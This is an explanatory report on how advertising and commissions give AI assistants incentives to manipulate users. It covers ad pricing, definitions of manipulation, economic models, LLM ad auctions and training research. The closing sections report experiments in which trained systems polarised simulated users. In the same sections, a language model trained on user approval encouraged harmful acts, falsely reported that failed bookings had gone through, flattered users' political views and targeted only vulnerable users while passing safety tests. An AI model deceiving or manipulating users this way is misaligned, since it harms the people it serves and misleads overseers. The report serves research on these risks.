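# Advertising-funded AI assistants: the incentive to manipulate users, and the safeguards proposed

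## How advertising reaches AI assistants, and what counts as manipulation

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that has learned to write from a vast body of text. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude for facts and advice, and sometimes let them act on their behalf, for instance by looking for a product. Sellers have an interest in what an assistant recommends, and several of the companies that run assistants now charge sellers for access to their users. The search company Perplexity started experimenting with ads in 2024, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* Microsoft brought ads to Copilot a few months later. Google now shows them in AI Mode and Amazon in Rufus, and OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026.

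By December 2026, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion, compared with about $50 billion for OpenAI as a whole, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The ads go to people on the free tier and the Go plan. Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that these people make up the vast majority of ChatGPT's roughly 1 billion weekly users.

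Advertising can create a conflict of interest, because the best answer for the user may not be the one that earns the company most. Schneier on Security gives the example of an assistant that suggests a hotel chain for a holiday. The chain may be the best choice, or it may pay a kickback for every mention, and the traveller can't tell from the answer.

### How an assistant earns from sellers

AI assistants today mostly use separated ads, which are labelled and appear next to or below an answer. Qiu and Mei (2026) report this in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, based on the main assistants' official documentation as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Copilot both show ads below the response. Microsoft uses the whole conversation to choose Copilot's ads, then adds a line explaining the connection. Google places ads above, below and, in some markets, within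 its AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search pages.

A woven-in ad is promotion inside the text of an answer. Qiu and Mei knew of no working product whose maker discloses an auction for such placements, but academic proposals describe them. In some, advertisers bid on individual tokens (the fragments of words that a model produces one at a time), and in others they bid on the passages that a system retrieves before it writes. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT, Mint reported. Native advertising usually takes the form of the content around it, but OpenAI's phrase could also mean a nicer-looking card below the answer.

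Sellers can also pay the assistant's operator a commission, either a fee or a share of the sale, when a user buys something. Commissions are easiest to collect if the purchase happens inside the chat. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a feature for such purchases, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 and shelved it six months later. The article concludes that ChatGPT may be better at influencing a purchase than at completing one. Perplexity still lets people in the United States buy through its assistant, and states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among the related products.

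A company can also keep ads out of the conversation and make its money elsewhere. Meta says it may use what people tell its assistant to personalise the ads they see on its other services. This can make money without changing the assistant's answers, but it gives Meta a reason to want long conversations in which people reveal a lot.

Commercial interests can influence an assistant without paying its maker. Qiu and Mei note that a company may favour its own products, and that an outside seller may write web pages or product descriptions so that a model picks them up and repeats them. Outside sellers could influence even Claude this way, though its maker, Anthropic, has promised to keep it free of ads.

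### What each price rewards

Advertisers pay for online ads in three standard ways: per thousand views (CPM), per click (CPC), or per purchase or other action, such as signing up (CPA). Under each, the company that shows the ad earns money from a different user behaviour.

Under CPM (cost per thousand views) pricing, the company earns money each time an ad appears, so it earns more when users have more and longer conversations and when each conversation contains more ads. ChatGPT's ads launched at $60 per thousand views, and the price had fallen as low as $25 ten weeks later, according to Digiday's *OpenAI turns on cost-per-click ads inside ChatGPT*.

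Under cost-per-click (CPC) pricing, OpenAI earns nothing from an ad view unless someone clicks. Digiday found advertisers bidding $3 to $5 a click. At $4, an ad needs 15 clicks per thousand views to match the original price of $60 per thousand views. At $22, the top of the range reported in September in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), three clicks would be enough. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that a click can show that an ad was relevant and helped someone move forward. Asad Awan, the company's head of ads monetisation, added that charging by the click gives OpenAI a reason to improve relevance and targeting, according to AdExchanger's *Will OpenAI’s New Measurement Tools And Ads Manager Prove Its Worth*. Both points are reasonable, but misleading headlines also draw clicks, and OpenAI is paid the same for them.

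Under CPA, the advertiser pays only for the final act, such as a sale. If a shop spends $400 and makes ten sales, each sale has cost it $40. The Keyword, a trade site, says this shifts risk to the platform, which now absorbs the cost of every view and click that ends in no sale. The platform no longer gains from empty clicks, but it is rewarded only for getting the user to buy, whether or not the user is glad of it afterwards.

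OpenAI lets advertisers aim for conversions, such as purchases or sign-ups, while paying for clicks or, in some cases, views. Its *Billing & Payment* (2026) states that "Ads are not billed per conversion." According to OpenAI's *Conversion-Optimized Campaigns*, the advertiser picks one event, such as a completed order, and enters a bid for it, say $100. The system then favours the clicks most likely to end in an order, but the advertiser still pays per click. The billing method is therefore a poor guide to what the system is optimising for.

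### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

None of this is manipulation yet. Philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation between two people, and the concept is harder to apply when one party is a program. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) sorts the competing definitions by four features and finds problems with all four.

Incentive, in their technical sense, exists where a behaviour raises the reward that a system receives in training. One can draw this as a diagram with arrows for cause and effect. If a path runs from the system's actions, through the user's beliefs or habits, to the reward, then the system has an incentive to influence those beliefs or habits. Two things strengthen it: how cheaply the system can change people, and how far ahead the training looks, since no system can get someone addicted in a single step. The company's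 incentive is a different thing. A firm may earn commissions and still train its model on a reward that has nothing to do with them. (The commissions can come back in by the side door, if the firm keeps testing new versions and retains the ones that earn more.)

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this is not a claim about a machine's mind. One proposal they review, by Ashton, has four conditions: the system had alternatives, it can observe the result, it foresees that its action will bring the result about, and the result benefits it. Checking the third condition requires access to the system's internal model of the world, which nobody can read directly from a language model. But if the definition left intent out, a harmful answer that a system produced once, at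 random, would count as manipulation. Another option is to look for intent in the people involved. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that a system's intention can derive from its designer's, though this becomes complicated once the system acts autonomously. When an assistant has written instructions to promote a sponsor, the designer's intention is very clear.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues lean towards making it a precondition for manipulation. They argue that influence you know about is persuasion if you accept it and coercion if you don't. But some manipulation happens in plain view. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give guilt trips as the classic example. The target of a guilt trip often sees what is going on, still has every option open, and gives in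 anyway. It is also unclear what a person has to know before influence stops being covert. For example, a ChatGPT user can learn from a label that somebody paid for an ad, but not which remark earlier in the conversation brought it up.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms you if you would have been better off, on balance, without it. But people often change their minds without an assistant, so someone has to decide what would have happened without the action, and for beliefs or political views that decision is itself political. Shopping is an easier case because at least the price can be measured.

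Deception, coercion and ordinary information are easier to define than manipulation. Deceivers try to make someone believe something they themselves think is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as only one kind of manipulation, because true statements can also manipulate. For example, you can keep a friend off a plane by telling them about real plane crashes. Coercion leaves a person's judgement intact but removes acceptable options until only one remains. Ordinary information changes what people believe and do, which is why they ask for it, so a definition of manipulation that included all influence would condemn every useful assistant.

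In advertising, manipulation can be defined as influence on a person's choices or beliefs that serves someone else's ends and works either covertly or by exploiting the person's weaknesses. Exploiting weaknesses is included to cover guilt trips, which can be done openly. Steering is a broader term for any push towards the option that a seller or platform prefers, and some steering is innocent.

### One request for a running shoe

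Suppose someone tells an assistant that they are new to running, have $100 to spend and are nervous about an old knee injury. The assistant compares three suitable shoes, and a labelled ad for a fourth appears below the answer. This ad is harmless because the answer would have been the same without it and the runner knows it is an ad.

If the assistant puts the fourth shoe at the top of its answer and notes that the maker paid for the position, it is steering the runner openly. The runner can discount the recommendation, but only up to a point, because they can't see which shoe would otherwise have been first. Without the note, the steering is covert. If the shoe is as good and as cheap as the others, it's hard to say what the runner has lost, apart from the chance to judge the advice knowing that the placement was paid for. This is already manipulation by the definition above, though not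 by one that requires material harm.

Now suppose the sponsor's shoe costs $160, and the answer dwells on its cushioning but leaves out two cheaper pairs that would suit a beginner better. Every sentence is true, but the runner overpays and has no way to notice. If the assistant also falsely claims that the price goes up tonight, it is deceiving the runner.

If a runner had just confided a fear of injuring their knee again, an assistant could exploit that fear even in an answer clearly labeled as sponsored, by saying, "You wouldn't want to risk that injury again over $60." A test for covertness alone would miss this case.

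A tester can roughly check for intent without access to the model's internals by moving the commission to a different shoe and asking again. If the assistant praises whichever shoe carries the commission across many such requests, chance is no longer a good explanation.

### Four levels of commercial influence

The shoe example stays within one conversation and mostly concerns one product. Qiu and Mei's wider scheme divides commercial influence into four tiers according to what it acts on.

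The lowest level is the product mention, for example when an answer names a particular shoe. A reader or a program can at least find the mention by searching the text for the name.

Framing comes next. Here a dominant treadmill maker might pay for answers that tell people to invest in a good treadmill. No brand appears, so there is nothing to put a "sponsored" label on, and the only way to detect the influence is to compare the answer with what the assistant would have written otherwise. Qiu and Mei put the mechanism into a formula. For a given user and a given request, with *T* standing for each category or theme that the answer might favour, it comes to this:

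$$P(\text{product}) = \sum_{T} P(T) \times P(\text{product} \mid T)$$

The chance that an answer mentions the product is the average of its chances under each theme, weighted by how often each theme occurs. Suppose an assistant recommends cushioned shoes in 40% of its answers, and names a certain brand in half of those answers and a tenth of the rest. It then names the brand in 26% of all answers (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1). If the assistant is changed to recommend cushioned shoes in 80% of its answers, that figure rises to 42%, even though the brand's chance of being named in each kind of answer stays the same.

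The redirection of actions influences what the user, or the assistant itself, does next. An assistant that books travel has to query some service, and if it queries only Expedia, the user won't see options available only on Booking.com. The answer can still be accurate and balanced about everything it contains. Detecting the influence would require knowing where the user would have gone without it, which the answer doesn't show.

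The highest level of influence is preference shaping, in which an assistant slightly favours one brand for months until the user comes to like it. Users would take the preference for their own taste. Because the influence is spread across many conversations, an investigator would have to follow people over time and separate the assistant's effect from that of everything else they saw.

The order of the levels isn't strict. Qiu and Mei note that a branded object in a generated image may be harder to spot than slanted framing in a text, and that one answer can work on several levels at once. They also concede that much of the evidence above the lowest level shows only that such influence is possible, and that there is little direct evidence of deployed systems shaping preferences for commercial ends. Existing pricing methods fit some levels better than others. Views and clicks need a distinct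 ad to count, so they suit product mentions. There is no standard way to sell framing. CPA comes closest to a price for redirected actions, and the nearest equivalent for preferences is the survey of brand attitudes that television advertisers have used for decades.

### Three questions for the evidence

Much of the argument about advertising in assistants mixes three questions that need different evidence: whether the company has an incentive to manipulate users, whether the system acts on that incentive, and whether the system might manipulate users without one. The company has the incentive if slanted advice earns more than honest advice, even after subtracting the revenue lost from users who would leave if they found out. Testing is needed to learn whether the system acts on it, because an incentive in training may have no effect. Carroll and colleagues list too little data, too little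 training and too little capability among the reasons. Even without the incentive, a language model can pick up manipulative habits from the novels and web pages it learned from.

Whether users are harmed remains an open question even when everyone agrees that an assistant's advice is slanted. Some people ignore the advice. Others would have bought the $160 shoe anyway, and a few may be happier with it than with the cheaper pair. Only a comparison with similar people who got unsponsored advice can separate these users from the runners who overpaid because of the assistant.

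## What economic models say about advice paid for by sellers

In 1998, two years before Google began selling ads, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers." The prediction appears in an appendix to the paper that introduced Google, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their example was a search for "cellular phone", where one of their prototype's top results was a study of how phone use distracts drivers. They thought a search engine that sold phone ads would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers. They also expected the market to tolerate subtle bias, such as a small ranking boost for friendly companies, because it is hard to detect.

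Brin and Page didn't work out when bias pays or what might hold it back. Economists have since built formal models of both.

### Commissions and biased intermediaries

*Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), by Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani, models advisers such as insurance brokers and doctors. Two firms sell rival products, and the customer can't tell which one suits them. The adviser knows more about this and cares about commissions, but also cares to some degree about giving suitable advice, since a bad match can lead to a lawsuit or damage the adviser's reputation.

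In this setting, an adviser gains by recommending the product less likely to suit the customer when the extra commission exceeds the expected cost of the added risk of a bad match. Suppose a bad match costs the adviser $50, and the adviser thinks product A has a 55% chance of being the right one and product B 45%. Recommending B makes a bad match 10 percentage points more likely, which costs the adviser $5 on average, so an extra commission of $6 would lead the adviser to recommend B. If the odds were 60 to 40, the expected cost would be $10 and the adviser would still recommend A. Commissions therefore bias advice mainly in close cases, where the customer also loses least.

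Commissions can also increase total welfare. The firm with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission, which tilts advice towards the product that is cheaper to supply, so capping commissions can reduce total welfare. Customers benefit only if firms pass on some of the saving through prices. In a companion paper, *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani add that a commission can pay for the work of finding the right product. This holds when customers are wary of the adviser's incentives. If customers naively believe the advice is unbiased, firms charge high prices and use high commissions to exploit them. Users of an AI assistant with a hidden commission are closer to these naive customers.

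*A Model of Biased Intermediation* (2019), by Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor, examines how a seller responds when an intermediary that consumers rely on favours it. The effect on consumers depends on whether the seller's interests conflict with theirs. They conflict when the seller earns more per customer by offering a worse deal, most obviously by raising the price. A seller who can count on extra customers then charges more, and the bias harms consumers. Running shoes look like an example, because price is the easiest thing for the favoured shoe company to change. Interests are congruent when a better product also earns the seller more per customer, as is roughly true of a free website that makes more money the longer people stay. Extra visitors make it worth investing more in the site, so the favoured seller may offer the better deal, and consumers can end up better off than with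 no bias.

### When steering a purchase pays

For a company that runs an assistant, the main cost of bad advice is probably losing the user. Suppose that steering one purchase earns a $6 commission and that a user is worth $40 in future profit. (Both figures are invented.) Steering pays if

$$6 > p \times 40$$

where *p* is the chance that the user notices and leaves because of it. The threshold is 6/40, or 15%. At a 10% chance, the company expects to lose $4 and comes out $2 ahead. At 20%, it expects to lose $8, and honest advice earns more.

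A user may notice steering and still stay, so *p* can be split into the chance that a user notices and the share of users who leave after noticing. The table shows the chance of noticing above which steering is no longer profitable.

| Situation | Share who leave after noticing | Future profit per user | Steering stops paying if the chance of noticing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who notices leaves | 100% | $40 | 15% |
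| Half leave | 50% | $40 | 30% |
| Switching is costly | 20% | $40 | 75% |
| Switching is very costly | 10% | $40 | Never: steering always pays |
| Good rivals exist | 90% | $40 | 17% |
| Good rivals exist and cut profits | 90% | $20 | 33% |

Switching costs for an assistant include losing saved chats and its memory of the user, and changing a habit. Once these costs are high enough, the company loses less than $6 even if it is caught every time, so it can steer users openly.

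Competition discourages steering by giving dissatisfied users somewhere to go, but it also lowers the future profit that a company risks by steering. In the last row of the table, the second effect is larger, so steering is slightly more tempting than in a market where half the users who notice it stay. Users also have less reason to leave if they think rivals steer too.

Steering some users can be profitable even when steering everyone is not, because some are less likely to notice. Suppose half of users compare prices and have a 35% chance of noticing and leaving, while the other half trust the assistant and have a 5% chance. The average is 20%, so steering everyone loses money, but steering only the trusting half earns $4 per purchase ($6 minus 5% of $40). An assistant that knows its users well could tell the two groups apart and steer only those least able to protect themselves.

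Outside testers, by contrast, weaken the incentive to steer users, because one discovery can reach everybody. If a company steers a million purchases, it earns $6 million. If a newspaper then exposes the practice and two million users leave, including many whom the company never steered, it loses $80 million. Steering becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 7.5%. Outside testing matters because individual users are poor at detecting steering. Qiu and Mei report that they often miss ads woven into a chatbot's answers.

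The threshold also depends on how much the company expects to earn by steering the same user later. If it expects another $60, that user is worth $100 rather than $40, and the threshold falls to 6%. So a patient company might steer rarely to protect its later earnings, even if it cares only about profit.

### Auctions for influence over generated text

In the examples so far, the commission is a fixed sum. Online ad platforms, however, usually let advertisers bid against each other, and since 2023 researchers, several of them at Google, have designed auctions for text written by language models. Much of this work aims to get advertisers to bid what a placement is worth to them, for instance by charging the winner only the lowest bid that would still have won. Whether the auction also benefits the reader depends on what it is designed to maximise.

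*Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes auctioning influence over each token of a text. Every advertiser supplies its own language model, and the system averages the models' probabilities for the next token, weighted by the bids. If an airline bids $2 and its model gives the word "fly" a 60% chance, while a resort bids $1 and its model gives it 15%, the combined chance is 45%. In a demonstration with an invented airline and an invented resort, the text went from advertising one to both to the other as the bids changed. Some of these ads promised 20% off flights or a week's stay for $1,000, which the prompts never mentioned. The averaging rule minimises the bid-weighted distance from the advertisers' own models and has no term for the reader, so nothing in the objective would discourage such promises. The design is meant for space reserved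 for commercial content, which limits the harm if readers know the space is commercial.

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) describes a related design in which advertisers pay to move the whole output closer to their preferences. They don't have to buy a particular mention, so what they pay for could include how the answer is framed.

Hajiaghayi, Lahaie and colleagues (2024), in *Ad Auctions for LLMs via Retrieval Augmented Generation*, build on a common technique in which a system looks up relevant documents before it writes. Their system looks up ads instead and chooses one for each passage, which can be a sentence, a paragraph or the whole answer. An ad's chance of selection is

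$$\frac{\text{bid} \times \text{relevance}}{\text{sum of bid} \times \text{relevance over all ads}}$$

In the auction proposed by Hajiaghayi and colleagues, an ad's chance of winning is proportional to its bid multiplied by its relevance, which stands for the expected rate of clicks. If one shoe ad has a relevance of 0.6 and a bid of $1, and another has a relevance of 0.3 and a bid of $3, the second wins 60% of the time, although it is half as relevant. The rule maximises what they call logarithmic social welfare, which balances efficiency against fairness between advertisers. They also measured how far the ads changed the output, but this measurement doesn't affect which ad wins. Placing several ads in one passage changed the output less than running a separate auction for each passage, but it also earned less.

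*Auctions with LLM Summaries* (Dubey, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an auction in which advertisers bid for prominence in a summary that a language model writes entirely from ads. In one version, prominence is measured in words. Three ads for golf lessons with nearly equal value got 25, 20 and 15 of the 60 words available. When one ad was worth far less than the other two, it got none and the others got 35 and 25. The auction maximises expected clicks multiplied by bids, so users' interests count only through their clicks.

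*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inserts ads after the language model has finished its answer. It places ready-made ads between passages and leaves the original sentences unchanged, so the platform can screen and label every ad. Advertisers bid on broad categories such as hotels, and the platform multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the category matches what the reader has in mind at that point. A $5 hotel bid with an 80% match counts as $4 and beats a $10 airline bid with a 30% match, which counts as $3.

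The order of the steps in this design protects the answer better than the earlier designs do, but Xu and colleagues define social welfare as the benefit to advertisers and the platform, leaving out users. Each winning advertiser pays for the loss it causes other advertisers by taking up space, but not for any annoyance it causes the reader. The platform also fixes the number of ads in advance, so the auction can't reject them all when none belongs in the answer.

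Of these designs, only the "neuron auctions" of May 2026 add a separate term for the user to what the platform maximises. Yun, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions*, look for the units inside a language model that make it more likely to name a certain brand, then sell advertisers the right to amplify them. The more units an advertiser buys, the more often the brand tends to appear. In one example, a user asks where to donate after a humanitarian crisis. The free option mentions the Red Cross briefly, a paid option adds more detail and a web link, and a dearer one moves the charity much closer to the start. The platform sets its prices to maximise

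$$\text{revenue} + w \times \text{answer quality}$$

where *w* is the weight it puts on users. Raising *w* improved the quality score and reduced revenue, in one case to zero.

However, answer quality here is the average of two scores, for relevance and coherence, assigned by another language model. Neither score measures whether the sponsor's product is the best choice for the user, so an answer recommending the $160 running shoe could get full marks on both. The platform also chooses *w*, and has no reason in this auction to set it high. A better term would measure what the user loses by following the advice, such as the extra $60 spent on the shoe, though that again requires an unsponsored answer for comparison.

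### Ads and subscriptions together

The auctions take the assistant as given. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, ask how ads change the quality and price of the service itself. Their paper dates from October 2026 and describes a single company with no competitors, which offers a menu of plans and commits to it. A plan combines a level of quality, an amount of advertising and a price. Higher quality can mean a more capable language model or a larger usage allowance, and each further improvement costs more to provide. A user's benefit from a plan is

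$$\theta \times q \times (1 - \delta a) - \text{price}$$

Here *θ* is how much the user values quality, from 0 to 1, and *q* is the plan's quality. The amount of advertising, *a*, also runs from 0 to 1, and *δ* is the share of quality that users lose when *a* is 1. If *δ* is 0.6, a plan with maximum advertising delivers 40% of its quality. Ji and colleagues explain that quality may fall because recommendations suit the user less well, and because users hold back personal details that would have improved the answer. They also assume that better service makes each ad worth more, for example because the assistant better understands what the user wants to buy.

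With subscriptions alone, the company gives no useful service to the half of users who value quality least, because a decent cheap plan would tempt other users away from the expensive ones. Ads can make it profitable to serve some of the users it would otherwise leave out.

Under Ji and colleagues' formulas, with the values from one of their illustrations, the lowest quarter of users still get nothing useful. Users from there to about the 67th percentile see the maximum amount of advertising and are better off than under subscriptions alone. Those between the 67th and 85th percentiles see some ads and are worse off. The top 15% see no ads and are also worse off.

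Premium subscribers lose because ads make the middle plans worse. They then have a less attractive plan to switch down to, so the company can charge them more for the same service. In the main version of the model, ads always increase the combined benefit to users and the company, even when users as a group lose. That total excludes advertisers' gains.

The effect of limiting ads depends heavily on the values assumed. In one example, where the maximum ad load cuts quality by 90%, users do best with a cap below that maximum. A cap at 78% of the maximum gives them about 18% more benefit than a ban and 55% more than no limit. But if some users still get no useful service when ads are unlimited, tightening the limit slightly makes users worse off overall, because some lose the service that ads were paying for. When computing gets cheaper, the company shows each user the same number of ads or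 fewer, but its total ad revenue can rise because the remaining ads are worth more. In one example, halving the cost of computing raised ad revenue by about 3.6%.

This model's main limitation for studying manipulation is that everyone in it knows how much ads reduce the quality of each plan. A user who picks a plan with ads has already taken the worse advice into account, so the model has no one like the runner who trusts a recommendation and overpays by $60. Ji and colleagues also leave for future work the possibility that a loss of trust would restrain the company, which is the only mechanism in the $6 example.

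### The case for ads, and what subscriptions change

Free access is the strongest argument for advertising. Running a capable language model is expensive, and many people can't or won't pay for one. In the illustration above, ads pay for a quarter of all users to get some useful service when they would otherwise have none. Ads can also be useful to the people who see them. Qiu and Mei point out that people have limited attention and may benefit when a system shows them a relevant product. A small company with a good new shoe may have no other way to reach a beginner who has never heard of it.

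An ad kept separate from the answer can provide both benefits, paying for the service and telling the runner about the new shoe, without slanting the advice. Anyone defending slanted advice would have to show that separate ads can't bring in enough money, and none of these models establishes that.

In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 64.6% called ads in answers unacceptable and 4.2% called them acceptable. But the group was small and highly educated, and people who dislike ads may not be willing to pay to avoid them. Better evidence would come from what users choose when they have to give something up to avoid ads. Ji and colleagues note that when OpenAI introduced ads, people on the free plan could turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

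Subscriptions remove one conflict of interest, provided the company takes no money from sellers. It then earns the same whether the runner buys the $100 shoe or the $160 one. A company that charges a flat monthly fee also has less reason to prolong conversations than one paid per thousand ad views, because each extra message costs money to answer and brings in no revenue.

A company funded by subscriptions still needs people to renew and, ideally, to upgrade. Its assistant can keep subscribers honestly by being useful, but it could also do so by flattering them, making them feel dependent on it or playing down a rival that would suit them better. To encourage upgrades, the company also has an incentive to keep its cheaper plans worse than they need to be. *Monetizing Intelligence* shows this effect in a model with subscriptions alone. A user at the 75th percentile gets a quality of 0.5, although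 0.75 would be worth providing at the assumed cost.

Subscriptions replace the conflict of interest over what to recommend with pressure to keep users subscribed and sell them more expensive plans. That seems better for users who want advice about purchases, since the company no longer gains when they pick the wrong product. It's less clearly better for users who turn to an assistant for companionship, where the more likely danger is dependence.

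Combining advertising and subscriptions doesn't cancel out the problems of either. In the model, the company shows the maximum amount of advertising to the half of users who value quality least. The ads earn money, and because they are annoying, they also make the cheap plan less attractive to people who might pay for an ad-free one.

### The size of the effect

Theory can't show how large any of these effects is. In the first example, steering is profitable if the chance of losing the user is 14% but not if it is 16%, and the arithmetic can't show which figure is closer to the truth. Theory also can't determine how much an adviser cares about a bad match in Inderst and Ottaviani's model, or the share of quality that ads destroy in *Monetizing Intelligence*. Ji and colleagues' central assumption is that better service makes ads more valuable. They acknowledge that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI's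 descriptions of their ad systems motivate this assumption but don't establish it.

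## What systems learn when they are rewarded for clicks, engagement or approval

Training might lead an assistant to slant its advice even if nobody at the company decides that it should. The economic models assume that somebody does. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It’s Going to Be a Disaster*, argues that if ad revenue becomes a key measure of success, AI systems "will naturally evolve strategies for influence that no human engineer explicitly designed." Barcay runs the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for the responsible use of technology. His example is a 22-year-old who asks an assistant how to impress at her first job interview. The assistant starts with her clothes, perhaps because fashion retailers bring in more ad revenue than career counsellors.

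Barcay gives no experimental evidence for this. The claim holds only if manipulating users raises the metric the company trains on, and training on that metric leads the system to manipulate them. Researchers have looked for both effects in simulated recommenders and language models, and Meta has trained an ad-writing model on real clicks.

### How changing the user can earn reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earned the most. In an invented example, a recommender shows someone 30 articles in a row and earns one point per click. The person clicks on 40% of articles about running, their favourite topic, so showing only those would earn about 12 clicks. But suppose that ten alarming articles about injuries, which this person clicks on only 10% of the time, would worry them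 enough that they then clicked on 70% of articles about protective gear. Showing those ten articles followed by 20 about protective gear would earn about 15 clicks, one from the first ten and 14 from the other 20.

Whether training favours the alarming plan depends on how much weight it gives to later clicks:

$$\text{value} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here *r*₁ is the reward for the current article, *r*₂ the reward for the next one, and so on. The engineers choose *γ*, a number from 0 to 1. If *γ* is 1, every click counts equally and worrying the reader scores higher, 15 to 12. If *γ* is below about 0.95, the later clicks count for too little and worrying the reader scores lower. If *γ* is 0, only a click on the current article counts, so an article with a 40% chance of a click always scores higher than one with a 10% chance.

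So training a system only on immediate responses rewards it less for changing what people want. It can still reward the system for exploiting what they already want or fear, since a misleading headline gets its click at once.

### Recommenders that changed their simulated users

Making a program short-sighted also takes more than setting *γ* to 0. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns it half a point more now but loses it a full point in the next round. A program that maximizes only its score in the current round should therefore defect, and under ordinary training the programs nearly always did.

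Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that had been cooperating benefited from their own earlier moves, so they tended to score well when the copies were compared. In large populations the programs often ended up cooperating, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. A company that trains its assistant on single replies, but keeps whichever version brings people back most often, could recreate the long-term incentive in the same way.

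In a simulation of how this might affect users, Krueger and colleagues rewarded a toy news recommender for correctly predicting clicks. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and how often users came back depended on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner than with ordinary training, and its users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until only one type was left. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning about its users or by ending up with more predictable ones, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two. But the changes in users were built into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that population-based training can speed them up. It did so only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60%, and at lower accuracy it changed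 users less than ordinary training did.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) looked for a strategy that appears deliberate, which they call "user tampering": a recommender makes at least one choice it would not have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. Their recommender made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans simplified this effect from research on social media users.

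The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it switched to left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not use the strategy on centrists, since it had no way to polarise them. It also used the strategy on simulated users whose profiles were not in the training data.

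This is the 15-click plan from the invented example, and nobody programmed it. It gained little over a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then stuck with whichever had done best, which earned about as much reward. About a third of those random picks came from the opposing side and polarised partisan users by accident, so the crude rule isn't quite an honest recommender. Still, when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the algorithm kept learning the tampering strategy, even though a milder one would have earned nearly as much.

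### Training on users' approval

These recommenders could only choose between a few items, whereas a language model can write anything and so has many more ways to earn a reward. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, the researchers trained the model to write more replies like those rated highly and fewer like those rated poorly.

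They chose four situations in which they expected trouble, and at first every simulated user was willing to reward a bad reply. Within a few rounds, the model had learned the following:

- When users in therapy-like conversations wanted support for drug use, theft or violence, it encouraged them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it claimed that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to put the user off instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.
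- When users weren't sure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.
- When users asked political questions, it agreed with the views they implied, however extreme.

It is unrealistic to assume that users reward every bad reply, particularly in therapy, where many people value hard truths. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy experiment with only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users such encouragement and gave the other 98% suitable advice. It distinguished the two groups by their background descriptions, which at first implied that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

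In the earlier calculation, a company made money by steering only the customers least likely to notice. Here, training produced the same selectivity without an instruction to look for vulnerable people. This selectivity also makes the problem easy to miss. An inspector who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a user from the 2%. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, as the model scored about the same after the 2% training as before.

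The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the model could not build relationships with users over weeks. It learned to exploit weaknesses that users already had, and training a model to pursue only short-term reward does not prevent this. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm, but they attributed this to unstable training.

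The researchers' attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the model safer than it was. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful-looking conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. In the therapy and political settings, the filter let through only borderline replies, but training on those was enough to make the model clearly harmful.

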